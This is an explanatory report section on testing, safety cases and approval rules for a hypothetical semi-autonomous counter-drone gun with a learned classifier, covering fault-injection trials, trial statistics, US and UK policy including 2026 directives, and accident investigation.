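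The commander responsible for both missed drones and helicopters shot down by mistake should decide how many missed drones to accept to avoid losing one helicopter, because no formula can determine that number. The commander should decide before the gun is in use, and the team should record the decision beside the constraint, along with the traffic figures it was based on. Otherwise the programmer who writes the code for handling a lost signal will make the choice, probably without knowing it.

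## Testing with real operators and deliberate faults

The gun's safety constraints contain exact limits, but several of the figures used to set them are still guesses. Nobody has measured how often an operator misses a veto, or whether a camera check takes 15 s. Trials replace these guesses with measurements and show whether the constraints hold when something goes wrong.

### Turning a failure mode into a test

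A test needs a starting situation, a fault or difficulty to introduce, a correct response, a measurement, and a pass-fail limit. In one of the gun's failure modes, a veto lapses when the radar loses a track and regains it under a new number. To check for this, the tester presents a harmless track, waits for the veto, cuts the radar feed for 2 s, and restores it. The gun must not start a new countdown. The tester then repeats the test with longer gaps and with a drone nearby, because the software might carry the veto over to the wrong track.

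Operators will sometimes accept a label without looking at the picture, whatever the design, so a test of this failure mode has to estimate how often it happens, whereas one counterexample is enough to show that software breaks a rule. The team should set the acceptable rate before the trials so that a disappointing result doesn't influence the choice.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "failure path testing", in which testers feed a system invalid, unexpected or borderline inputs and check that it recovers or fails safely. For the gun, they would try identification data 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 s old, because the limit is 2 s. The guidebook notes that mapping every path to failure is hard in a complex system. A team can start with the STPA scenarios that lead to a death.

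Tests should also go beyond the conditions the system was designed for. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from the Pentagon's acquisition university, calls for stressing a system at least to the limits of its expected use, and for stressing some systems beyond those limits. The gun's testers should therefore include drones flying at 75 m/s, which leave the operator 12 s, to see whether operators veto blindly, freeze or let the gun fire.

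### From the meeting room to the base

Testing usually starts with a desk review, in which operators and engineers talk through an engagement using a drawing of the screen and a stopwatch. Real operators then sit at a mock console while software simulates the radar, the aircraft and the gun, so the team can run hundreds of raids in any weather.

In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the real console, link and fire-control computer to a simulated radar and gun. They can then measure delays that they had only assumed in simulation. Range trials add real drones, a real radar and a camera that must detect targets in haze.

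In the operational test, ordinary crews use the gun after the normal training course, at night and while handling their other duties. The engineers who designed the screen are poor substitutes because they know what every symbol means. For cybersecurity, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires the operational test to have representative users and a representative environment.

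Testers can also combine stages through "live, virtual and constructive" testing, which brings real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces into one exercise. For example, a real helicopter could approach the gun while the operator's screen also displays nine simulated drones.

### Injecting faults

Waiting for faults to occur naturally takes too long, so testers cause them. The autonomy guidebook from the Department of Defense recommends a separate test interface through which testers can alter sensor readings, insert software faults and override control algorithms while recording the results. For the gun, with illustrative faults:

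| Where | Injected fault | Correct response | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A track jumps 300 m sideways for 1 s | Software marks the label as doubtful | Share of jumps marked |
| Communications | Vetoes reach the gun 2 s late | Console warns that the gun has not confirmed the veto; operator presses "hold fire" | Time from warning to hold |
| Learned function | A helicopter gets a drone label with 97% confidence | Operator vetoes | Share of vetoes missed or late |
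| Display | The camera picture freezes while the countdown continues | Operator notices and vetoes | Time from freeze to veto |

Realistic faults are hardest to inject into the learned function. The real classifier's errors cluster on helicopters that fly low and nose-on, so operators who become good at catching random errors might still miss these. Once a trained classifier exists, replaying tracks it has mislabelled is a better test than replacing its labels at random.

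Injected errors also let the team measure how often operators fail to veto after a false label, instead of assuming a rate of 55%. If operators miss 40 of 200 injected false labels, the missed-veto rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 26%. Combined with the classifier's 2% error rate, that gives about four firings per 1,000 harmless tracks (0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004). Without injection, testers would need about 10,000 harmless tracks to see 200 false labels.

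Operators who expect a fault look harder for one. Sessions should therefore be long and mostly uneventful, and operators should not know which tracks the testers have altered.

### A hidden person in place of the machine

Testers can study how operators and machines interact before the software exists. In the "Wizard of Oz" technique, which dates from the early 1980s, a hidden person plays the machine while participants believe they are dealing with a computer.

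For the gun, an experimenter in another room could send the labels, following a script that sets the 8 s delay and specifies which helicopters to mislabel. The team could then compare two screen layouts at the concept stage.

The experimenter simulating the machine must take care not to be more capable than the planned system, since people tend to help a struggling colleague. The technique shows how operators respond only to failures that the script's writers thought of, and it provides no evidence about which failures the finished classifier will have.

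### Two experiments with a simulated drone

*Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, by Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, reports two experiments set up like the 2021 drone experiment by Demir and colleagues. Participants served as navigator and photographer. A hidden experimenter played the autonomous pilot over text chat, imitating the limited language of a real software agent from earlier research.

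In the first experiment, 22 teams each flew ten 40-minute missions over two sessions. After one mission without failures, every mission included an automation failure and an autonomy failure. In an automation failure, part of a screen went blank for five to seven minutes, and team members had to ask one another for the missing figures. In an autonomy failure, the pilot malfunctioned for seven minutes, repeatedly asking for information it already had, misunderstanding a height or speed, or leaving before the photographer had a good picture. The last mission ended with a simulated cyberattack.

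The second experiment had 30 teams, five missions and some harder failures, such as a gradual shutdown of every screen. Ten teams had standard training, ten were coached to pass on information promptly, and ten were told in advance that the agent was imperfect and that they should be persistent with it.

Grimm and colleagues scored each mission, recorded whether the team photographed the affected target, and measured how quickly it worked at each target. They also measured how much the whole system changed its behaviour. Software recorded 39 signals every second, including messages, camera settings and airspeed, and calculated the entropy of their combined states over a moving window of 120 s:

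entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of the window that the system spends in each state. A system that never changes state has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its time equally among four states has an entropy of 2. The researchers treated high entropy as a sign that the team was reorganising, and measured how long after a failure the reorganisation started, peaked and ended.

In both experiments, teams reorganised more during failures than in routine flight. Autonomy failures caused more reorganisation than automation failures, so a teammate that misunderstands seems to disrupt a team more than a blank screen. In the first experiment, teams that reorganised faster during autonomy failures also tended to work faster at the target. The correlations were about −0.33 for the signals from the vehicle, so speed of reorganisation accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in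 how fast teams worked at the target.

Many teams coped well. In 29 of them, the most common pattern was good performance on both the affected target and the next one. Nine usually recovered only at the next target, and 19 usually did poorly on both. (The counts add up to 57 although 52 teams took part, perhaps because some teams had two equally common patterns.)

The main finding, that failures cause reorganisation, appeared twice and is fairly solid. The correlations are weaker evidence because Grimm and colleagues calculated 192 of them in the first experiment alone, and about ten would pass the usual 5% test by chance. They concentrated on the larger ones instead of using a stricter test, so individual results need repeating. The predictions about training mostly failed, so this analysis gives no basis for choosing a training course. Teams warned about the agent showed the expected link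 between fast reorganisation and good performance in automation failures, but not in the autonomy failures the warning was meant to prepare them for.

The participants came from in and around a university, not from military units. The failures they faced lasted minutes, whereas the gun's operator has only seconds to respond, and the 120 s window is twice as long as a drone's flight to the base. The gun's team could also use a hidden experimenter and planned failures, but it would need different measurements.

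### What to measure in an operator

The most useful measurements come from the system's own log and show whether the operator noticed the fault, how long it took, and whether the takeover was correct. Averages can hide the worst cases, which matter most. If seven of ten operators notice a frozen picture after 6 s on average and three never notice, a reported mean detection time of 6 s leaves out those three.

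Logs do not explain why an operator was late, so testers add other instruments:

| Quantity | Common instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index: six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration | Operators fill it in afterwards, so a 10 s peak may disappear |
| Awareness of the situation | Freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask what is happening and what comes next | Interrupts the task and partly tests memory |
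| Trust | Questionnaire on whether the machine seems dependable or deceptive | What people report may differ from what they do |
| Time to detect a fault | Log, eye tracker or spoken report | Looking at a fault is not the same as recognising it |
| Correct takeovers | Log compared with the true identity of each track | Needs many trials if errors are rare |

In early studies, people who used the workload index to rate the same task twice gave scores that correlated at about 0.8. That is repeatable enough to compare two consoles across a group of operators, but not to certify one person as fit for duty.

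Awareness is harder to measure. Studies that both froze the screen to question operators and asked them to rate their own awareness have found little agreement between the two measures, probably because people cannot rate their knowledge of something they missed. For the gun, it is better to ask about the actual tracks, such as which aircraft are friendly and which countdown will end first.

Trust questionnaires work best as a supplement to separate counts of how often operators accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), operational testers also evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, recognise unexpected behaviour, and react in time to prevent harm. Those abilities are closer to what the gun's operator needs than a feeling of trust is.

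### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose the team wants to show that the gun fires at fewer than one in 1,000 harmless tracks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without a failure, that limit is 3%. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, about 4,740 if one failure occurs, or about 6,300 if two occur. The team has to choose the permitted number of failures beforehand, because testing until the figures look good reduces the confidence below 95%.

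A gun that meets the requirement may still fail the test. If the true rate is one in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is only about 22%. The rate would have to be about one in 28,000 for the gun to have a 90% chance of passing.

Independence is a further problem, because one operator's trials resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

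1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of trials per operator and *r* measures how similar one operator's results are. Let *r* be 0.05. If ten operators complete 300 trials each, the divisor is about 16, and the 3,000 trials are worth about 190 independent ones. With 100 operators and 30 trials each, they are worth about 1,220. Recruiting more operators therefore helps far more than keeping the same ten for another month.

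### What simulation can replace

Running 3,000 range trials would take 375 days at eight helicopter approaches a day. Simulating them would take 250 hours at five minutes each, and testers could divide that time among several consoles. Simulation also lets testers create conditions too rare or dangerous to stage with a crewed helicopter.

Software can also choose the test conditions. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes programs that automatically vary weather, terrain and sensor noise, and others that search for conditions where results change sharply. The gun's results change sharply at a detection range of 2.15 km, because at 50 m/s a closer first detection leaves less than 15 s for the camera check. The team will learn more from range flights that start near that distance than from repeated flights from 3 km.

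All this depends on the simulator behaving like the real system. Suppose the simulated camera picture is too sharp, and checks take 13 s on average when they would take 15 s at the base. With the 4 s standard deviation assumed earlier, the team would estimate a 14% chance that two checks overrun the available 32 s, when the real chance is 36%. More simulated trials would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. Testers should therefore fly some of the same scenarios on the range and compare times and errors before they rely on the other simulated results.

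Agreement in those scenarios does not validate the simulator for other scenarios. A simulator with flat ground could produce 3,000 runs without a failure, but none of them would include a helicopter hidden behind a ridge.

### When the software changes

Trial results apply only to the version tested. Suppose the gun passes 3,000 trials, the developers retrain its classifier, and 1% of tracks now get a different label. The old trials provide no evidence about the new labels. In the worst case, the gun could fire at ten in 1,000 harmless tracks, ten times the limit.

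According to the Department of Defense, retraining can produce a different model even on the same inputs, and compressing a model to fit another computer may also affect it. Under the department's manual, test plans should state when models are retrained and what retesting follows.

A practical approach is to run the old and new classifiers on the same recorded tracks and send operators the tracks that the two classify differently. This takes far less work than 3,000 new trials, though it can miss changes on tracks that nobody recorded. The recordings also have to be new to the developers, since a classifier can do very well on examples it has already seen. The US manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that testers withhold from the developers.

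### Making the trial itself safe

Trials put people near unfinished machines, as when two drone boats collided in a 2025 US Navy trial. In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) separates design hazards from hazards that testing creates, and proposes using STPA for both.

In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner used STPA to analyze a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320, converted to six electric propellers. The losses they considered included lost test data as well as injury and damage. They identified 73 ways the 33 control actions could be unsafe, then looked for causes and misleading feedback behind each.

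One unsafe command was to activate the emergency system during a ground test while the parachute was armed. The remedy was to check the arming switch and make sure nobody stood near the aircraft. Another unsafe command was to switch off the autopilot by accident while operators changed seats, so the team banned seat changes in flight. An indicator showed whether the automatic flight controller was healthy, but not whether it was in control. The gun's operator had a similar problem with the expiring hold.

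Some outputs became test points, and others became checklist items or simulator training. The team also had to warn operators that the simulator did not model out-of-control flight correctly, so they should practise the control inputs and ignore the simulated response.

McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours to learn the method, and they report that applying it took much longer than a traditional test hazard analysis. They think the method probably finds more risks, but they give no count from a traditional analysis of the same aircraft. They also dropped unsafe actions that required several failures at once, which kept the work manageable, but real accidents often involve several failures.

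In the gun's trials, for example, it would be unsafe to inject a false drone label while the gun is loaded and a crewed helicopter is in range. A key switch could make it physically impossible to connect the test interface and the firing circuit at the same time. With the test interface connected, the gun would still track and aim, and a recorder would count the shots it would have fired.

The run-time monitor can also protect people during trials. The Department of Defense expects such monitors to permit bolder tests, but warns that defining the safe limits is difficult and that the monitor also needs testing. Testers should record every command that the monitor blocks as a failure of the fire-control software, because otherwise unsafe software will appear safe when the monitor works well.

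### Official guidance, and who applies it

US guidance has grown quickly. The Department of Defense's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect in December 2024, together with the instruction it falls under, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The manual requires each test strategy to include a plan for evaluating people and machines as a team. It does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI.

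Guidebooks followed in 2025, including the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it.

The autonomy guidebook gives different testing advice for each form of human control. With a person in the loop, testers focus on whether the screen helps that person make an informed decision. With a person on the loop, as with the gun, they test whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the operator, and whether the operator responds well. With nobody in the loop, they test whether the machine acts reliably within its orders.

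This advice is incomplete for the gun. A classifier that labels a helicopter as a drone with high confidence detects no anomaly and raises no alert, so testers also need trials in which the machine errs without alerting the operator. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures for human–machine teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

British guidance is less specific about trials. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (2024), covers AI throughout its life, including testing, and Defence Standard 00-251 sets human factors requirements for defence systems generally. A project could also test the sample requirements that Boardman and McNeish report, once it has set numerical values for terms such as "sufficient time".

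In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office, which issued the manual, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The armed services' own agencies run most operational tests, so the cut mainly affects independent oversight. That oversight still matters for the gun, because a programme team under pressure to deliver has little reason to question its own simulator. Britain, by contrast, extended its main contract for test ranges in 2025, keeping the company QinetiQ for five more years, to 2033.

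## Approving the system and reopening the analysis after changes

After the trials, an authority decides whether the gun may enter service and within what limits. Its officials cannot reread every table and test log, so in Britain developers give them a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. American programmes rely more on hazard records and formal acceptance of each risk, but reviewers there must still judge whether the evidence supports the claims.

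### One branch of the gun's safety case

A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as "the gun is safe enough to defend this base under one operator". The argument breaks this claim into narrower ones until a test or calculation can support each one. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, with separate symbols for claims, arguments, evidence and the context in which the claims hold.

For friendly helicopters, the gun's team might claim that the gun will fire at no more than one in 10,000 approaches. Nine in ten helicopters use the corridor, where the run-time monitor blocks firing. The claim then holds if the gun fires at no more than one in 1,000 of the others:

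0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

| Part of the branch | Entry (illustrative) | A reviewer's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Gun fires at no more than one in 10,000 helicopter approaches | Does this include visiting aircraft? |
| Context | This base, drones up to 50 m/s, the tested version of the classifier | Who would notice a change? |
| Supporting claim | Gun cannot fire into the corridor | Do the monitor and the fire-control software share a bearing sensor? |
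| Evidence | No shots as the gun turned through the blocked sector; a year of flight logs | Do pilots keep to the corridor in bad weather? |
| Supporting claim | Outside the corridor, gun fires at no more than one in 1,000 approaches | Did the trials include the hardest approaches? |
| Evidence | 3,000 trials with harmless tracks and no firing | How many of those tracks were helicopters? |

The most serious doubt is how many helicopters the trials included. If the testers drew the tracks from the base's ordinary traffic, only about 40 in every 990 were helicopters flying low and nose-on, or about 120 of the 3,000 trials. A run of 120 clean trials supports a limit of only one in 40, but all 3,000 together support about one in 1,000, which looks sufficient. If the other helicopters fly low and nose-on, the results are consistent with the system firing at one in 400 approaches, 25 times the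 claimed limit.

Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. Some defeaters concern the evidence itself, for example if testers used an older version of the software. Others, like the helicopter count, concern whether sound evidence supports the claim. A team should record each defeater with its answer so the next reviewer doesn't have to rediscover it.

The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. Leveson's more general criticism of safety cases is that people told to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One remedy is to pay a separate team to argue that the gun is unsafe.

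### York's method for autonomous systems

In 2022 researchers at the University of York published SACE, a guide to building safety cases for autonomous systems in complex environments. It has eight stages, each with a template for the argument:

1. Define the operating context and justify the definition.
2. Identify scenarios in which the system could become hazardous.
3. Describe how the system will operate safely in those scenarios.
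4. Derive safety requirements for each level of the design.
5. Show that the design meets them.
6. Find and manage hazardous failures in the design.
7. Show that the system remains safe if it leaves its operating context.
8. Verify the safety requirements.

A companion guide, AMLAS, covers learned functions, from their requirements and training data to their deployment. The team would use AMLAS to write a separate argument for the gun's classifier, then attach it to the argument for the whole gun.

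Stage 7 is particularly useful for the gun. The first stage should have revealed the ridge, but a team can overlook it, so the team also has to show what the gun does when an aircraft appears closer than expected. Requiring the aircraft to be on the operator's screen for a minimum time before the firing sequence would be a good answer, because it works whatever caused the late detection. SACE covers autonomous systems in general, so a military team has to add the case of an enemy who deliberately pushes the gun outside its operating conditions. The helicopter count could still go unchallenged through all eight stages, because a well-organised argument can rest on poor evidence.

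### "Safe to operate itself safely"

In British military practice, equipment authorities show that a machine is "safe to operate", and training authorities ensure that its crew can "operate safely". Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, compare these to a car's annual roadworthiness test and its driver's licence. They argue that neither process suits a machine with learned behaviour, because equipment authorities cannot assess such behaviour with their usual software grades and training authorities have no expertise in training data. They therefore propose a third certificate, "safe to operate itself safely".

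Spayne and colleagues' model has layers of assurance that range from single computations, through the platform and its training data, to the system's effect on local communities. A project team considers every layer in each of six steps: prepare the organisation, map the requirements and surroundings, assess the risks, decide whether to continue, monitor the system in service, and dispose of it. When deciding whether to continue, the team must also ask whether the system needs autonomy at all. Spayne and colleagues expect some systems will never be certified.

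A new system would receive only interim accreditation for a specific environment. Full accreditation would follow after extensive safe use, and the authority could withdraw it at any time. This is sensible, but service records can reveal a bad system much faster than they can confirm a good one. With 40 helicopter approaches a month, a year without an unintended engagement supports an upper limit of about 0.6% (3/480) on the chance of one per approach. Supporting the rate of one in 10,000 claimed for the gun would take about 62 years without an unintended engagement, and the count would start again whenever the developers retrained the classifier.

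There is little evidence for the proposal. In 2024 Spayne and colleagues called the model hypothetical and were still validating it through interviews with duty holders (the officers accountable for risks to life), commanders, developers and other specialists. Interviews can show whether these people find the model workable, but testing whether it leads to better decisions would require a trial on a real programme. The paper also doesn't make clear how the model applies to the gun. It illustrates separate certificates for partly automated systems and the third certificate for highly autonomous ones, but the gun falls between the two, since it acts alone within a defined area and a human can override it.

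### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires senior officials to review a weapon twice unless it is exempt. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

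At the first review, the officials check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the design minimises failures leading to unintended engagements, and that the programme has planned realistic tests. At the second review, the weapon must have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions, according to an official Department of Defense summary. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) notes that the 2023 edition added a full-page flowchart of these decisions.

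The gun is exempt from both senior reviews because it is a static defence that engages only equipment. A version meant to shoot at the people launching the drones would need both. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but not the legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) lists this waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes".

The rules on testing and interfaces apply to exempt weapons too. Programmes must rigorously verify hardware and software and test the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. The gun's expiring hold would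 have failed these interface requirements because the only sign of the change was a word in the corner of the screen.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out that the 2012 edition did not require this. The 2023 edition kept the same looser standard of human judgement, so a supplier cannot cite compliance with the directive as proof that a person approves each shot.

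### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early November, so any changes are unknown and the 2023 edition is still the one to work from. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

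The White House order calls for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator who has 2 s to stop the gun can monitor it but can hardly correct it, so a strict reading of that definition would favour more interaction analysis.

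US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might provoke such an incident to make a host country close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy may therefore want the gun to hit a helicopter, and may be willing to lose a few drones to make that happen.

Congress may set some of the requirements by law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft would write the existing reviews into statute. It would also require ways to intervene in or end an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for operators, and records of how a system selects targets. The House committee's version mostly leaves such details to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote in summer 2026, it was unclear whether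 the Senate's text would pass.

### British policy and the legal review

Britain's JSP 936 applies five ethical principles to AI throughout defence, two of which bear directly on failure and interaction analysis. "Reliability" calls for systems that perform dependably in their intended use, and "understanding" calls for people who know enough about an AI system to work with it properly. To support a claim that the gun meets either principle, a team needs both a list of the classifier's failures and trials with real operators.

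Lawyers also need the failure analysis. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that are parties to it, including Britain, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful, so the lawyers need the classifier's error rates, preferably split by operating conditions. The protocol also requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If a veto has no effect during the gun's 20 s firing sequence, an operator who recognises a civilian aircraft in that time cannot comply.

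### Which changes reopen the analysis

Approval applies to a particular system in particular conditions. The Department of Defense requires new senior approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Changes made after operational testing also require further tests to show that critical safety features still work. For weapons exempt from senior approval, the same list of changes is a good starting point for deciding when to reopen the analysis, though it omits changes in the operator's workload.

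| Change | Assumption that may no longer hold | Analysis to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Error rates and the inputs that cause errors | Classifier's FMEA rows, replayed tracks, trials on changed labels |
| New sensor | Detection range, delays, resemblance to the training data | Exchange timings, classifier tests, limits based on sensor data |
| New operating conditions | Terrain, weather, mix of traffic | Share of alarms that are right, operator's time, firing sectors |
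| More guns per operator | One countdown at a time | Task timing, error estimates, combinations of commands |
| New tactics | How drones arrive, or who starts an engagement | Raid timings, contexts of unsafe commands, operator trials |

New tactics are the easiest of these changes to miss because the equipment stays the same. For example, a unit that had ordered every shot might begin to let the gun fire unless someone vetoed it, as the April doctrine reportedly envisages for future systems. The gun could then fire because an operator was inattentive, whereas before it would not have fired without an order.

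Teams can reopen the analysis after a change only if they know about it. The White House wants contracts or other measures to stop suppliers from materially modifying military AI without the government's knowledge and approval, which should rule out unannounced retraining of the gun's classifier. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 covers AI tools that write software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Although the instruction concerns coding tools, the classifier needs a similar record.

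### A better radar

Suppose the team replaces the gun's radar with one that detects aircraft at 4 km instead of 3 km. For an aircraft flying at 50 m/s, the operator's time grows from 32 s to 52 s (4,000/50 − 28), enough for three camera checks instead of two. A programme manager might reasonably ask why an improvement needs a new analysis.

The new radar also covers about 1.8 times the area (4²/3²). If harmless traffic is spread evenly, the gun now tracks about 1,760 harmless objects for every 10 hostile drones, instead of 990. At the same 2% error rate, false alarms rise from about 20 to about 35, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 32% to 21%. The error rate may also rise, because the classifier was trained on the old radar's signals.

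The longer countdown also conflicts with the rule that only one may run at a time. Drones that arrive 40 s apart used to get one countdown each. With a 52 s countdown they overlap, and every second drone needs an explicit order to fire. The team therefore has to redo the following:

- *FMEA*: add the new radar's failures and rescore the classifier with a new count of traffic.
- *Fault tree*: replace the error rates of the classifier and the operator.
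- *Paired decision-loop diagram*: enter new times, including how long an operator takes to recognise a small, distant aircraft on camera.
- *STPA*: reconsider when operators hold fire. If they do so as soon as a helicopter appears, each hold now starts 20 s earlier and leaves the base undefended for longer.
- *Constraints*: derive the 2 s limit on identification data again from the new radar's accuracy, and reconsider the single countdown.
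- *Trials*: replay recorded tracks, fly some approaches from 4 km, and test operators with the higher rate of false alarms.
- *Safety case*: replace the outdated evidence and look for new defeaters.

After a new radar is installed, the team can keep its tests of the veto button, the firing circuit and the blocked sector, because none of them uses radar data. But someone should confirm that the radar doesn't share a computer or power supply with the monitor. Without a record of the assumptions behind each constraint, the safe choice would be to repeat everything.

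### Fast approval for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 bars the services from repeating safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk, and the ban covers a weapon only while its configuration and "use case" stay the same, according to the official release carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A gun with a new radar or a retrained classifier arguably has a different configuration.

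The memorandum also favours approval in other ways. If another service or agency has already cleared a component or a use, approvers must draw on that organisation's documents. Interim approvals, which may be conditional or time-limited, let a unit use a weapon while the remaining paperwork is completed. Legal reviews should take about 10 days from receipt of the necessary information, so the failure analysis has to be ready before the lawyers start. ExecutiveGov reports that every refusal needs a signed explanation. Vincent reports that the corrected copy of 5 November mainly changed which lawyers coordinate the reviews.

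The argument for fast approval is that people die while a useful weapon waits. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and that a joint task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and approved safety measures. Suppose one armed drone attacks a base each month, each attack would kill 0.2 people on average without the gun, and the gun would stop four in five. The gun would then save 0.16 lives a month, so spending six months repeating a review that finds nothing new would lead to about one more death. These figures are illustrative, but opponents of fast approval often leave out the deaths that occur during a delay.

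The argument for reopening the analysis when a system moves is that a new setting can create new risks. Suppose a unit moves the gun to a base with 40 helicopter approaches a month and four people on board each helicopter. If the gun shoots down one in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.016 lives a month. If a ridge raises the rate to one in 1,000, the expected loss is 0.16, as many as the gun saves. Yet the move changes neither the system nor its configuration, and it does not change the use case if that means defending a base against small drones. Civilian air traffic also varies from base to base. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports a separate agreement to that effect, which US agencies signed in November 2026.

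The exception for material changes is circular in practice, because finding out whether a change creates a new risk takes some analysis. A short check of the new site's terrain and traffic would be enough to start with. A two-week delay would lead to about 0.07 more deaths. If the check found the ridge, restoring the original rate would save about 0.14 lives a month, or 1.7 over a year. The check is therefore worth the delay if the chance that the new site has an undetected problem of this size is more than about 4%. Since a refusal requires a signed explanation and a quick approval apparently does not, an approver with doubts has a reason to skip even this check.

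An interim approval could avoid most of the delay. The unit could install the gun at once and keep it on hold by default, and an operator would release fire only after identifying a drone. The approval should name the person who will check the site and expire on a fixed date, because otherwise the unit would have little reason to finish the check.

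## Learning from accidents

Accidents and near misses also reopen the analysis. Investigators look for the causes of the event and should ask why the earlier analysis did not prevent it.

### From an event back to the tables

Investigators secure the recorded data, build a timeline, and work out why each person and program acted as they did. They then look up each step of the timeline in the failure tables and constraints. There are three possible results:

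- The team never listed the failure. It adds a row and asks why its method missed it, because the same gap may hide other failures.
- The team listed the failure but rated it too low or left it unfixed. It corrects the rating and finds out who accepted the risk, and on what evidence.
- The team listed the failure and added a safeguard that did not work. It repairs both the safeguard and the test that the safeguard had passed.

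Suppose a friendly helicopter flying at 50 m/s clears a ridge 2.2 km from the gun. In the first version of the design, the operator has 16 s (2,200/50 − 28) and the camera check takes 15 s, so the veto arrives with 1 s to spare. The unit would count this as a correct veto. An investigator who looked at the timing would find that the FMEA lists "veto arrives late", but only with a slow operator or a faulty link as the cause. The team would then add terrain as a cause, rescore the row, write the ridge into the operating conditions, and require a minimum time on the screen before firing. It would also add a trial in which aircraft first appear at 2.2 km.

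Near misses are valuable because they are so common. In the earlier example, the classifier mislabels 12 low, nose-on helicopters in every 1,000 tracks. Each one that the operator vetoes in time is an error the unit can study without having lost an aircraft.

The findings of an accident investigation have to reach every other base that uses the same software. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that many autonomous weapons of the same type can fail in the same way at the same time.

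### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. It was deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

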